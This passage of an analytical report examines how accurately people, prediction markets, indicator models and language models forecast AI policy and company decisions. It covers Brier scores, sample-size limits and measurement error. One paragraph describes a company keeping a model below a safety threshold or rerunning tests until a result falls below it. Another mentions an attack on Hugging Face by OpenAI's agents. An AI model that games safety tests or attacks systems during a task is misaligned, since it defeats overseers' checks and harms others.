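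The forecast on reporting looks worst, but its score depends on what the question asked. Less than six months after the workshop, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above a certain size to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no such federal rule was in force when 2026 began. The 15% forecast has a squared error of 0.72 if the question asked whether a rule would ever take effect, and 0.02 if it asked whether one would be in force at the deadline. In a set of ten questions, this difference alone would change the average Brier score by 0.07, more than the gap between Metaculus's 2023 record and the score from always forecasting 50%.

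It is also ambiguous whether the Seoul commitments of May 2024 count as a joint commitment, because they are a joint promise to limit development but each company sets its own thresholds. A 50% forecast gets 0.25 whether or not they count, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the score here.

Except on reporting requirements, the participants' pessimism about binding US rules has held up. They gave every such rule a chance of 15% or less, though a forecaster who always answered "no" would have done slightly better on the rules that weren't adopted. The one rule that governments adopted, at least for a while, had the same forecast as one they didn't, so the workshop provides little evidence that experts can tell which policies will succeed.

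The participants also thought that if one policy was adopted, another probably would be too. They gave the software rule a 7% chance and the rule plus export controls a 5% chance, which implies about a 71% chance of export controls if the software rule were adopted. A model that treated the two as independent would have given a far lower chance of both.

In their most interesting forecast, they gave a 30% chance of US computing limits by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. A disaster counted if it led a senior official of the US, the UK, France, China or Russia to express concern in public, and they gave an 80% chance of one by 2030. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might qualify, but it came in July 2026, too late to test the 30% forecast. If nothing before 2025 counts as a catastrophe, only the 10% forecast can be scored.

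The workshop's published forecasts don't cover a pause by a single company, which was the decision outsiders had the least information about in 2026.

### Prediction markets on AI bills

Traders in a prediction market buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 26 cents implies a chance of about 26%. Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, has had many markets on AI policy.

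California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, is a good test because it was close to the kind of decision that suits a small model. Newsom signs more than four in five of the bills that reach him, so a forecaster using that base rate would have given SB 1047 at least an 80% chance of being signed, for a squared error of at least 0.64. Shortly before the veto, the probabilities in related markets shown on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* were 26% that the bill would become law and 75% that Newsom would veto it, for squared errors of 0.07 and 0.06. Traders knew that large technology companies opposed the bill and that Newsom had voiced doubts about it.

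An indicator for industry opposition might have caught this too, but the forecaster would have had to choose that indicator and its weight before the veto.

The people on Metaculus were less sure than their final number suggests. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 …* (2024) ended with a forecast of 1%, after the veto. Metaculus also publishes a score that covers the whole period from 6 August to 30 September:

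score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p), averaged over time

Here p is the probability given to what happened. A constant 50% scores 0 and certainty scores 100. The crowd's 19.9 is what a constant forecast of 57% for "no" would score, which means a 43% chance of the bill becoming law. That constant forecast would have a squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.0001 for the final forecast.

How accurate a market looks depends on when someone records its price. One copy of Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity …* showed related markets giving a 28% chance that the US would make large buyers of AI chips report their usage before 2026, and a 37% chance that it would restrict foreign access to some AI services. A later copy showed 3% and 9%. Prices drift towards zero as a deadline approaches and nothing happens, so a market that looks accurate in the final week may have been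 useless to someone planning a year ahead.

Some of these markets had so few traders that one person's opinion could move the price a long way. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on SB 1047 attracted 28 traders and about 33,000 units of play money. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* attracted 17 traders and 5,700 units. It resolved "yes" after Newsom signed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes as a weaker sequel to SB 1047. Earlier, when that market had 13 traders, its probability was 52%, an error of 0.23.

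The same page had a market on "Texas HB 1709 / TRAIGA", a proposed AI law, at 3%. HB 1709 died, but Texas passed a narrower version of TRAIGA in June 2025 as HB 149. The price was almost perfect if only HB 1709 counts, but its squared error was 0.94 if any bill named TRAIGA does.

### Why scores from different questions don't compare

It is tempting to line up all these scores and pick the lowest, but a Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use a standard formula that separates the two:

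Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − resolution

Here b is the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The first term, which depends only on the questions, is the score a forecaster would get by forecasting b every time. Calibration error is high when, for example, events given a 40% chance happen 60% of the time. Resolution is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

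In an invented example, 12 of 100 state AI bills pass. A forecaster gives 20 of the bills a 40% chance, and eight of them pass. The other 80 get a 5% chance, and four pass. The first term, uncertainty, is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. Calibration error is zero because both groups passed at exactly the forecast rate. Resolution is 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.12)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.12)², or about 0.020. The Brier score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution, which is 0.106 + 0 − 0.020, or about 0.086.

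On a real set of 1,499 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro improved on the base rate by 35%, while the invented forecaster improved on its easier baseline by only 19%. Gemini's raw score of 0.134 looks much worse than the invented forecaster's, but 29% of its questions had the answer "yes", so forecasting the base rate every time would have scored about 0.207.

Comparing each score with its own base rate only partly corrects for difficulty, because two sets of questions can have the same share of "yes" answers and still differ in how hard they are. Forecasts also get easier closer to the event. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could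 60 days ahead. A test that takes one group's forecasts in January and the other's in June would mostly measure the difference in timing. A fair comparison requires everyone to answer the same questions at the same time.

### Language models

Language models have improved quickly as forecasters, so results from even a year ago can understate their current accuracy. The table gives the best Brier score in three tests.

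| Test | Questions | What the models could use | Best model | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | 464 from Metaculus, July–December 2024 | News summaries | 0.135 | – |
| Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 written by AI, late 2025 | Web research | 0.134 | 0.207 |
| Li and colleagues | About 1,500 from Polymarket, after June 2025 | The question only | 0.183 | 0.216 |

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that OpenAI's o3, the best of twelve models, was still clearly worse than a group of expert forecasters. o3 scored better on politics (0.120) than on economics (0.135; lower is better). The political questions were about events such as when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and how popular they would be, not about laws.

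*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject, because its largest group of questions, 337 of the 1,499, concerned regulatory and policy actions. However, the 0.134 figure covers all topics, and an AI system decided the outcomes, getting about 5% of them wrong.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave the models only the question. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude beat the base rate by only 11% to 15%, and newer versions did no better than older ones. On the 64 political questions, the scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.219. Much of language-model forecasters' accuracy seems to come from access to news. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of eleven Metaculus analyses, cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times as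 high.

None of these three tests used the same questions for current models and top humans. Metaculus has done this in a series of tournaments, using a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". For a yes-or-no question, the comparison is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. From April to June 2025, the bots averaged −20, so they typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In early 2026, on 99 shared questions, the average was −1.25, or about 1% less. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots may even have been slightly better. As individuals, the humans still led, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot.

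The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's comments, while the bots had an hour and a half. The questions ranged from petrol prices to elections. One was whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" on 1 May 2026, and the answer was yes. That is an official decision about an AI company, but one question isn't enough to show who forecasts such decisions better.

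The Hindustan Times reports that by September 2026, AI systems had come first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Its questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

The evidence from *ForecastBench*, another continuing test, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, but the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024. The institute therefore had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it planned to ask them again in autumn 2026.

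Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters still lead on questions taken from prediction markets, by 80.3 to 75.8. On this scale, according to Epoch AI, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for AI policy because a question about a bill in Congress is much more like a market question than like the database questions in the other half of the test, such as whether an economic figure will rise. The human record on market questions is also thin. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the test's scoring code, notes that the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 database questions.

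Trading profits are a poor substitute for such tests. According to the Hindustan Times, one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days and all lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. Profit depends on timing and stake size as well as accuracy, and successful traders get more publicity than unsuccessful ones.

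Policy forecasts often answer conditional questions, such as whether Congress would act after a serious AI incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind superforecasters. Even so, Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British company, already supplies a large American firm with scenarios for regulation in its industry.

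### Has anyone compared them all?

No well-known study has tested people, markets and an indicator model on the same AI policy questions. Le and colleagues tested a language model and a simple rule, based only on the jurisdiction, on the same policies, but they included no human forecasters or market prices.

Stiglitz's test on the Supreme Court's 2024 term is probably the closest comparison for official decisions. The model that used six characteristics came within a few points of the human forecasters' accuracy, but so did always answering "reverse".

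Outside politics, a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets' errors on sports results and film revenues were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Reeves takes this as a sign that simple models may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* disagrees, because leagues try to make matches even, which leaves little to predict. In the sports data, adding the teams and their records to a forecast based only on who was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points. The market reduced it by another 0.4 points, half the size of that improvement, so by that measure market prices reflected a good deal of information that the model lacked.

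It isn't clear which of these cases AI laws resemble. In both sports and film, the statistical model had hundreds of similar past events to learn from and the markets had many traders, but AI policy often lacks both.

People can also use indicators directly. In a workshop described in IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, six forecasters and five policy experts saw data on whether governments or private companies had developed comparable inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. They then estimated the chance that a US government project, rather than a private one, would build the first AI system at a specified advanced level. The average was 34%. The forecasters alone averaged 28%, which implies about 41% for the policy experts, even though both groups had seen the same data.

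Cost is a weaker reason to use an indicator model now that AI forecasts are cheap. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the makers of the best bots spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, forecasting each of the 1,500 or so state AI bills of 2026 once would cost around $2,100. An indicator model would cost even less, but few users would care about the difference.

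The remaining advantage of forecasting from a few indicators is that we can test the method on past events without worrying that it learned the outcomes in training, as a language model may have. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* questions several claims that models match superforecasters. It cites research showing that models forecast very differently when instructed to ignore outcomes in their training data than when the data doesn't include those outcomes.

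Indicators may also be most useful inside the newer systems. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament, 40% of those in the top 15 said their bots explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of those in the bottom half of the winners. The survey had only 39 respondents, and the makers who calculated base rates may simply have been more careful in general.

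## How margins of error limit these forecasts

Most accuracy figures for forecasts of AI decisions come from a few dozen cases at most, so luck could have made them much higher or lower. The cases are also often linked, the indicators are hard to measure, and governments and companies change how they make decisions. We can roughly calculate how much error each of these problems adds.

### Few cases

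Suppose a model gets a share a of n decisions right. Its true accuracy, t, is the share it would get right over a very long run of similar decisions. By chance, the observed share varies around t with a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/n). The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, contains every value of t that lies within a chosen number of standard deviations, c, of the observed share. Solving for t gives

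(a + c²/2n ± c√(a(1 − a)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n)

where c is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 37 correct forecasts out of 48, the formula gives 0.75 ± 0.12, or 0.63 to 0.87.

The table applies it to Le and colleagues' pilot and, in the last two rows, to their simpler rule based on public concern and industry cost.

| Result | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pilot decisions | 37 of 48 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
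| Hard pilot decisions only | 19 of 29 | 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| Decisions simulated in sequence | 15 of 17 | 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Measures the rule expected to fail | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| Measures the rule expected to pass | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 |

The interval for the hard decisions includes 0.5, so the agents may do no better on them than guessing by coin flip. The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence, because guessing by coin flip would get all three forecasts right one time in eight. The simpler textbook interval, a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n), has zero width when every forecast is correct, which would wrongly imply that the rule never fails.

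The margin of error shrinks slowly as decisions accumulate. A forecaster needs around 270 decisions to measure an accuracy of about 77% to within five points either way.

The same formula applies to pauses at AI companies. There were pauses in three of the four quarters with a disclosed incident, which gives an interval of 30% to 95% for the chance of a pause in such a quarter. There were pauses in two of the twelve other quarters, which gives an interval of 5% to 45%. If incidents made no difference and the five pauses fell at random among the 16 quarters, at least three would fall in the four incident quarters about 6% of the time.

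A Wilson interval allows only for chance. If leakage inflated a model's score, its true accuracy could be below the whole interval.

### The next decision

If thousands of tests showed that a model was 77% accurate, the margin of error would be tiny, but the model would still have a 23% chance of being wrong about the next decision. Out of ten decisions, it would usually get between five and ten right. Testing the model on more past cases makes the accuracy estimate more precise, but only better information about the decision itself, such as how a committee's members plan to vote, can reduce the remaining error.

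A forecast probability also has both kinds of uncertainty. In the invented chatbot-law example from the start of the report, one state had z = −0.3 and a 43% chance of passing the law. If the standard error of z is 0.5, the 95% interval for z runs from −1.28 to 0.68, which puts the probability between 22% and 66%. A company deciding whether to prepare for the law still needs a single probability, and averaging over the plausible values of z again gives about 43%. The width of the range matters more to someone deciding whether to collect more data.

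For rare events, the average probability can differ a lot from the model's central forecast. If z is −3, the formula gives 5%, but if z has a standard error of 1.5, the average is about 10%. This is because raising z by a given amount increases the probability much more than lowering z by the same amount reduces it. A forecaster using a model fitted to few cases should therefore usually give less extreme probabilities than the formula does.

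### Linked cases

The Wilson interval also assumes that the cases are independent. The 50 states aren't independent in any one year, because they share national events such as a recession, an election or the release of ChatGPT. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent outcomes. So n linked cases carry as much information as this many independent ones:

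effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 50 states and a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them, the effective sample size is 50/5.9, or about 8.5. Adding more states could never raise it above 1/0.1, or 10, so a forecaster would learn more from additional years.

In 2025, 38 of the 50 states enacted AI laws. If the states were independent, the 95% interval for the chance that a state enacts an AI law in a year like 2025 would be 63% to 86%. With an effective sample of 8.5 states instead of 50, the interval is 43% to 93%.

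A correlation of 0.1 can reflect a strong shared influence, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in a series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later flip has a one-third chance. The correlation between any two later flips is only 1/9, even though each is twice as likely to land heads if the secret coin landed heads than if it landed tails.

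Paleka and colleagues use the example to show how linked questions distort forecasting contests. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who bets on the secret coin by always answering two-thirds gets about 0.22 if the bet is right and 0.33 if it's wrong. The forecaster who bets has a worse average score but wins about half the contests if there are enough flips. Policy questions about 2025 that forecasters answered in September 2024 were linked in the same way, because many of the answers depended on the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made on different dates, so that one election affects only one of the tests.

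The correlation is hard to estimate. A single year of data isn't enough, because every state experienced the same national events and there is nothing to compare them with. Forecasters need many years of data or have to assume a value. With 50 states, assuming a correlation of 0.02 gives an effective sample of about 25, while assuming 0.3 gives only about 3.

The company record has the same problem. All four company-quarters with a disclosed incident fall in July to September 2026, so the 6% calculated above makes the link between incidents and pauses look stronger than it is.

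### Telling two forecasters apart

To compare two forecasters who answered the same questions, we subtract one's squared error from the other's on each question and average the differences. The number of questions needed for a reliable comparison is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and d is the true gap between the two Brier scores. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard of significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.02, the forecasters need to answer about 780 questions. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples the number.

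Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.02 between a forecaster and a prediction market. They assume that the two forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points and that the events have close to even odds, which makes s about 0.15. They also test only whether the forecaster is better than the market, so they use 1.64 instead of 1.96. Both calculations are reasonable, and both require hundreds of questions.

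In one simulation, each forecaster answered about 350 questions. Three of the forecasters had some real information that the market lacked, and their scores were 0.003 to 0.005 better than the market's, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Comparing forecasts about AI bills in Congress is even harder because so few of the bills pass. In the invented example from the first section, a model's Brier score was about a sixth better than the base-rate forecast's, a gap of 0.004. The differences in score have a standard deviation of about 0.054. By the formula, detecting that gap would take roughly 1,500 bills, but members of Congress have introduced only 558 AI bills since 2015.

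Choosing the best of many forecasters adds another error. If ten models are all exactly as good as the market and each is tested on 100 questions with s at 0.2, each model's average difference from the market has a standard error of 0.02. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to beat the market by about 0.03 through luck alone. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top model in a ranking of many language models has probably been overestimated for this reason.

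Language models can also give different answers when someone repeats a test. Le and colleagues used a setting meant to make the models' answers as consistent as possible, but on their smallest test, a fifth of the predictions still differed between identical reruns. A ranking based on one run could therefore change on the next.

### Badly measured indicators

METR's *time horizon* is one of the best-known measures of AI capability. It's how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

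Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to z, the sum in the logistic formula, and that the forecast is 50% at about 22 hours, the middle of the interval on a log scale. The interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, so z runs from −1.35 to 1.35 and the forecast from 21% to 79%. Uncertainty about this one indicator is enough to change whether the decision looks likely.

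The table repeats the calculation for two other models, again with a forecast of 50% at the middle of each interval. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 95% interval for the time horizon | Range of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 15% to 85% |
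| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 14% to 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 21% to 79% |

According to METR, the intervals used to be narrower, typically extending by a factor of about two in each direction, which would give a range of 27% to 73%. They widened as models began to complete most of the test's tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which narrowed some intervals but also changed the estimates for models it had already tested. Forecasters therefore need to take all their values from the same version of the test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may measure a model late or skip it, so some values will be missing. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI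 research were getting harder to measure.

A doubling in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A weight per doubling fitted to early models could be wrong for later ones.

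Some measurement errors have little effect on the estimated growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same error affects all models, it adds a constant to the logarithm of every horizon, which changes the fitted b₀ but not the doubling time. The error would still matter for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as "add safeguards at 20 hours".

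An indicator can also be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. If he's right and a company's decisions depend on how well its model does real work, the benchmark would overstate the pressure to act. A single index of capability also hides differences. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra has Epoch AI's highest overall score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164, so which company appears to be ahead depends on the index a forecaster chooses.

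METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is similarly uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so in its six-week delay the company would lose as much progress as it used to make in 8 to 18 weeks.

### Polls and incident counts

Errors in an indicator also affect the weights. In a linear regression with one indicator, random measurement error shrinks the fitted weight to this share of its true value:

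V / (V + E)

Random measurement error shrinks an indicator's fitted weight to about V/(V + E) of its true weight, where V is the variance of the indicator's true values across cases and E is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose true support for AI regulation varies between states with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each state's poll has about 40 respondents and a standard error of 7 points. The fitted weight would be 4/(4 + 49), or about 8%, of the true weight. Because the polls were too small, a researcher might wrongly conclude that public opinion hardly matters.

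The smaller weight is right for forecasting as long as future polls are as noisy as past ones. If pollsters started surveying 4,000 people per state, the polls would be less noisy, and a forecaster still using the old weight would respond far too little to the results.

Polls also have errors that larger samples don't fix. Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and other researchers compared more than 4,000 late election polls with the results and reported in 2018 that the typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied. Polls on AI policy may have errors at least as large, but there is no election result to check them against. If ten extra points of concern about deepfakes add 1 to z, and the forecast is 50% in the middle of Le and colleagues' range of 66% to 87%, the forecast can be anywhere from 26% to 74% depending on which poll is used.

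Incident counts depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Le and colleagues searched 26 reports from the public AI Incident Database for failures of governance, such as a rule that nobody could enforce. Only seven qualified, and the rest were product harms, such as biased results, a self-driving car crash and a wrongful arrest. If each doubling of the count adds 1 to the forecast's log-odds, and the forecast is 50% halfway between 7 and 26 on a log scale, then a count of 7 gives a forecast of 28% and a count of 26 gives 72%.

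Researchers can test how much errors in the inputs matter by adding noise to them. Le and colleagues did this for a tool that ranks three policies for each of 15 goals, using scores they had assigned by hand on a scale from 0 to 1. When they randomly shifted each score by up to 0.1, the top choice stayed the same in 98.5% of trials. With shifts of up to 0.2, it stayed the same in 89%. The test covers only independent errors. If the person scoring the policies consistently rated laws that had failed as harder to implement, the errors would all run in the same direction, and the ranking could be wrong even if it seemed stable in the test.

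### When the decision-makers change

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships from one policy regime may not hold in another, because people change their behaviour when they expect different policies. His argument is now called the *Lucas critique*. A standard example is the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. If a government tries to exploit this by raising inflation, workers come to expect higher prices and demand higher wages, and unemployment stops falling. More data from the old regime doesn't help, because it doesn't show how people behave in the new one.

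US AI policy, for example, changed within days of the new administration taking office in January 2025. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day in office. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI.

Suppose a forecaster fits a model to data from the Biden years and finds that the log-odds of a new federal safety requirement within a year are z = −1 + 0.5 × the number of serious AI incidents. (The numbers are invented.) After four incidents, z is 1 and the forecast is 73%. With a standard error of 0.4 for z, the 95% interval is 55% to 86%. If the new administration responds to incidents in the same way but starts out much less willing to regulate, so that the constant falls from −1 to −4, the true chance is 12%. This is far outside the interval because the interval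 reflects only the uncertainty in estimating the Biden-era model.

Replacing the people in office is a more direct change than the one Lucas described, but his argument applies to how everyone else responds. State legislators may pass more laws if they expect no federal rules, and companies may disclose less once they no longer expect federal officials to ask. A model of state laws or company disclosures could therefore fail even if the same legislators and executives are still in place.

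A forecaster can prepare for a change like this by making a separate forecast for each possible election result and averaging them, weighted by the probability of each result. If each result has a 50% chance, forecasts of 73% and 12% average to about 43%. The second forecast is hard to make. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so a careful reader could have lowered the forecast, but a model fitted to the Biden years had no data to estimate the new constant from.

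### Forecasts and thresholds that change the decision

A published forecast can affect the decision it predicts. If a well-known forecaster gives an AI bill a 70% chance, its opponents may lobby harder, while a low forecast may persuade supporters to give up. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes publish a number that remains correct after people have reacted to it.

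Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast lower that chance by four points because opponents mobilise. The chance after publishing a forecast p is then 0.7 − 0.4p. Publishing 70% lowers the chance to 42%, so the forecast is too high even though it was right before publication. Publishing 50% lowers the chance to 50%, so that forecast is accurate. To find that number, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react, and there are hardly any data on this for AI policy.

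Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a company might add a safeguard whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a serious incident at 50% or more, and the safeguard might cut that chance from 80% to 20%. Any forecast of 50% or more would then lower the chance to 20%, while any forecast below 50% would leave it at 80%. The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 80% without the safeguard and 20% with it, but only one of them can be scored.

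Published thresholds also change behaviour. The US export controls of October 2022, which Le and colleagues use as a case study, barred sales to China of AI chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover them. A forecaster who assumed that chipmakers would not change their designs would have badly overestimated how many sales the original rule would stop.

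An AI company could similarly keep a model just below the capability threshold that triggers a safeguard, or test it until a result falls below. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, so each noisy test has a 50% chance of putting it below. A company that runs three independent tests and relies on the lowest result has an 87.5% chance of avoiding the safeguard. This can happen without deliberate cheating if staff look harder for mistakes in a test that would delay a release than in one that would allow it.

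Even without gaming, people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. To forecast Anthropic's response, an outsider would need to know whether the company agrees.

### Remedies

*Penalised regression* deals with having too few cases for the number of indicators. It chooses the weights that maximise the log likelihood minus a penalty, such as λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and the least certain ones move the most.

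We can estimate roughly how such a penalty would change Parinandi and colleagues' model of first state AI laws. If we treat each weight separately and assume true weights are typically about 0.5 in size, the penalty multiplies each fitted weight by 0.5²/(0.5² + standard error²). The weight on unemployment shrinks from −1.04 to −0.51, so each extra point multiplies the odds of adoption by 0.60 instead of 0.35. The weight on year shrinks from 2.94 to 1.2, so each later year multiplies the odds by about 3 instead of 19. Forecasts for 2025 would have been much less extreme. The penalty would also have given a finite weight to one-party control of the legislature, which the team had to drop from the model.

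But the penalty can't show whether inflation or the pandemic slowed adoption in 2021 and 2022, because the data don't contain that information. The forecaster also has to choose λ, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts cases left out of the fit. This method is unreliable with only 27 laws.

*Pooling* uses records of similar decisions as extra evidence. Suppose a hypothetical governor has signed four of ten AI bills and signs 80% of bills overall. If we count the overall rate as 20 extra bills, 16 of them signed, the estimated chance that the governor will sign the next AI bill is (4 + 16)/(10 + 20), or 67%. Le and colleagues pooled records of how companies, agencies and other stakeholders responded to past policies. Grouping the stakeholders by role raised the average number of earlier records per group from 3.2 to 63.9.

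Pooling can mislead because it treats different decision-makers as alike. If the governor really is more sceptical of AI bills, the 67% is too high. Choosing which decisions are similar and how many cases they should count for requires judgment, and ten AI bills are too few to correct a poor choice by much.

*Averaging models* reduces the errors they don't share. If m models have errors with the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the error variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/m times that of one model. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, the average has 82% of a single model's error variance, and adding more models can't lower this below 80%. Models fitted to the same data and indicators probably have highly correlated errors. Ten models fitted to the Biden years, for example, would all have missed the change in January 2025.

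*Registering forecasts in advance* prevents forecasters from adjusting a model after they learn the outcome, and it rules out most leakage. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, the forecaster combines the forecast with a secret number, computes a short code (a digital fingerprint) from the two and publishes only the code. Soon after the deadline, the forecaster reveals the forecast and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. A forecaster who feared influencing a decision could wait until it had been made, but then people who need the forecast beforehand couldn't use it.

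Registration works only if the forecaster reports every registered forecast. If someone registers 20 models that guess at random on ten yes-or-no decisions, at least one model has about a 19% chance of getting nine or more right. Registration also doesn't make an indicator more accurate or supply more cases. At 100 decisions a year, it would take almost eight years to reach the 780 decisions needed to detect a gap of 0.02, and by then at least one presidential election would have changed the conditions again.
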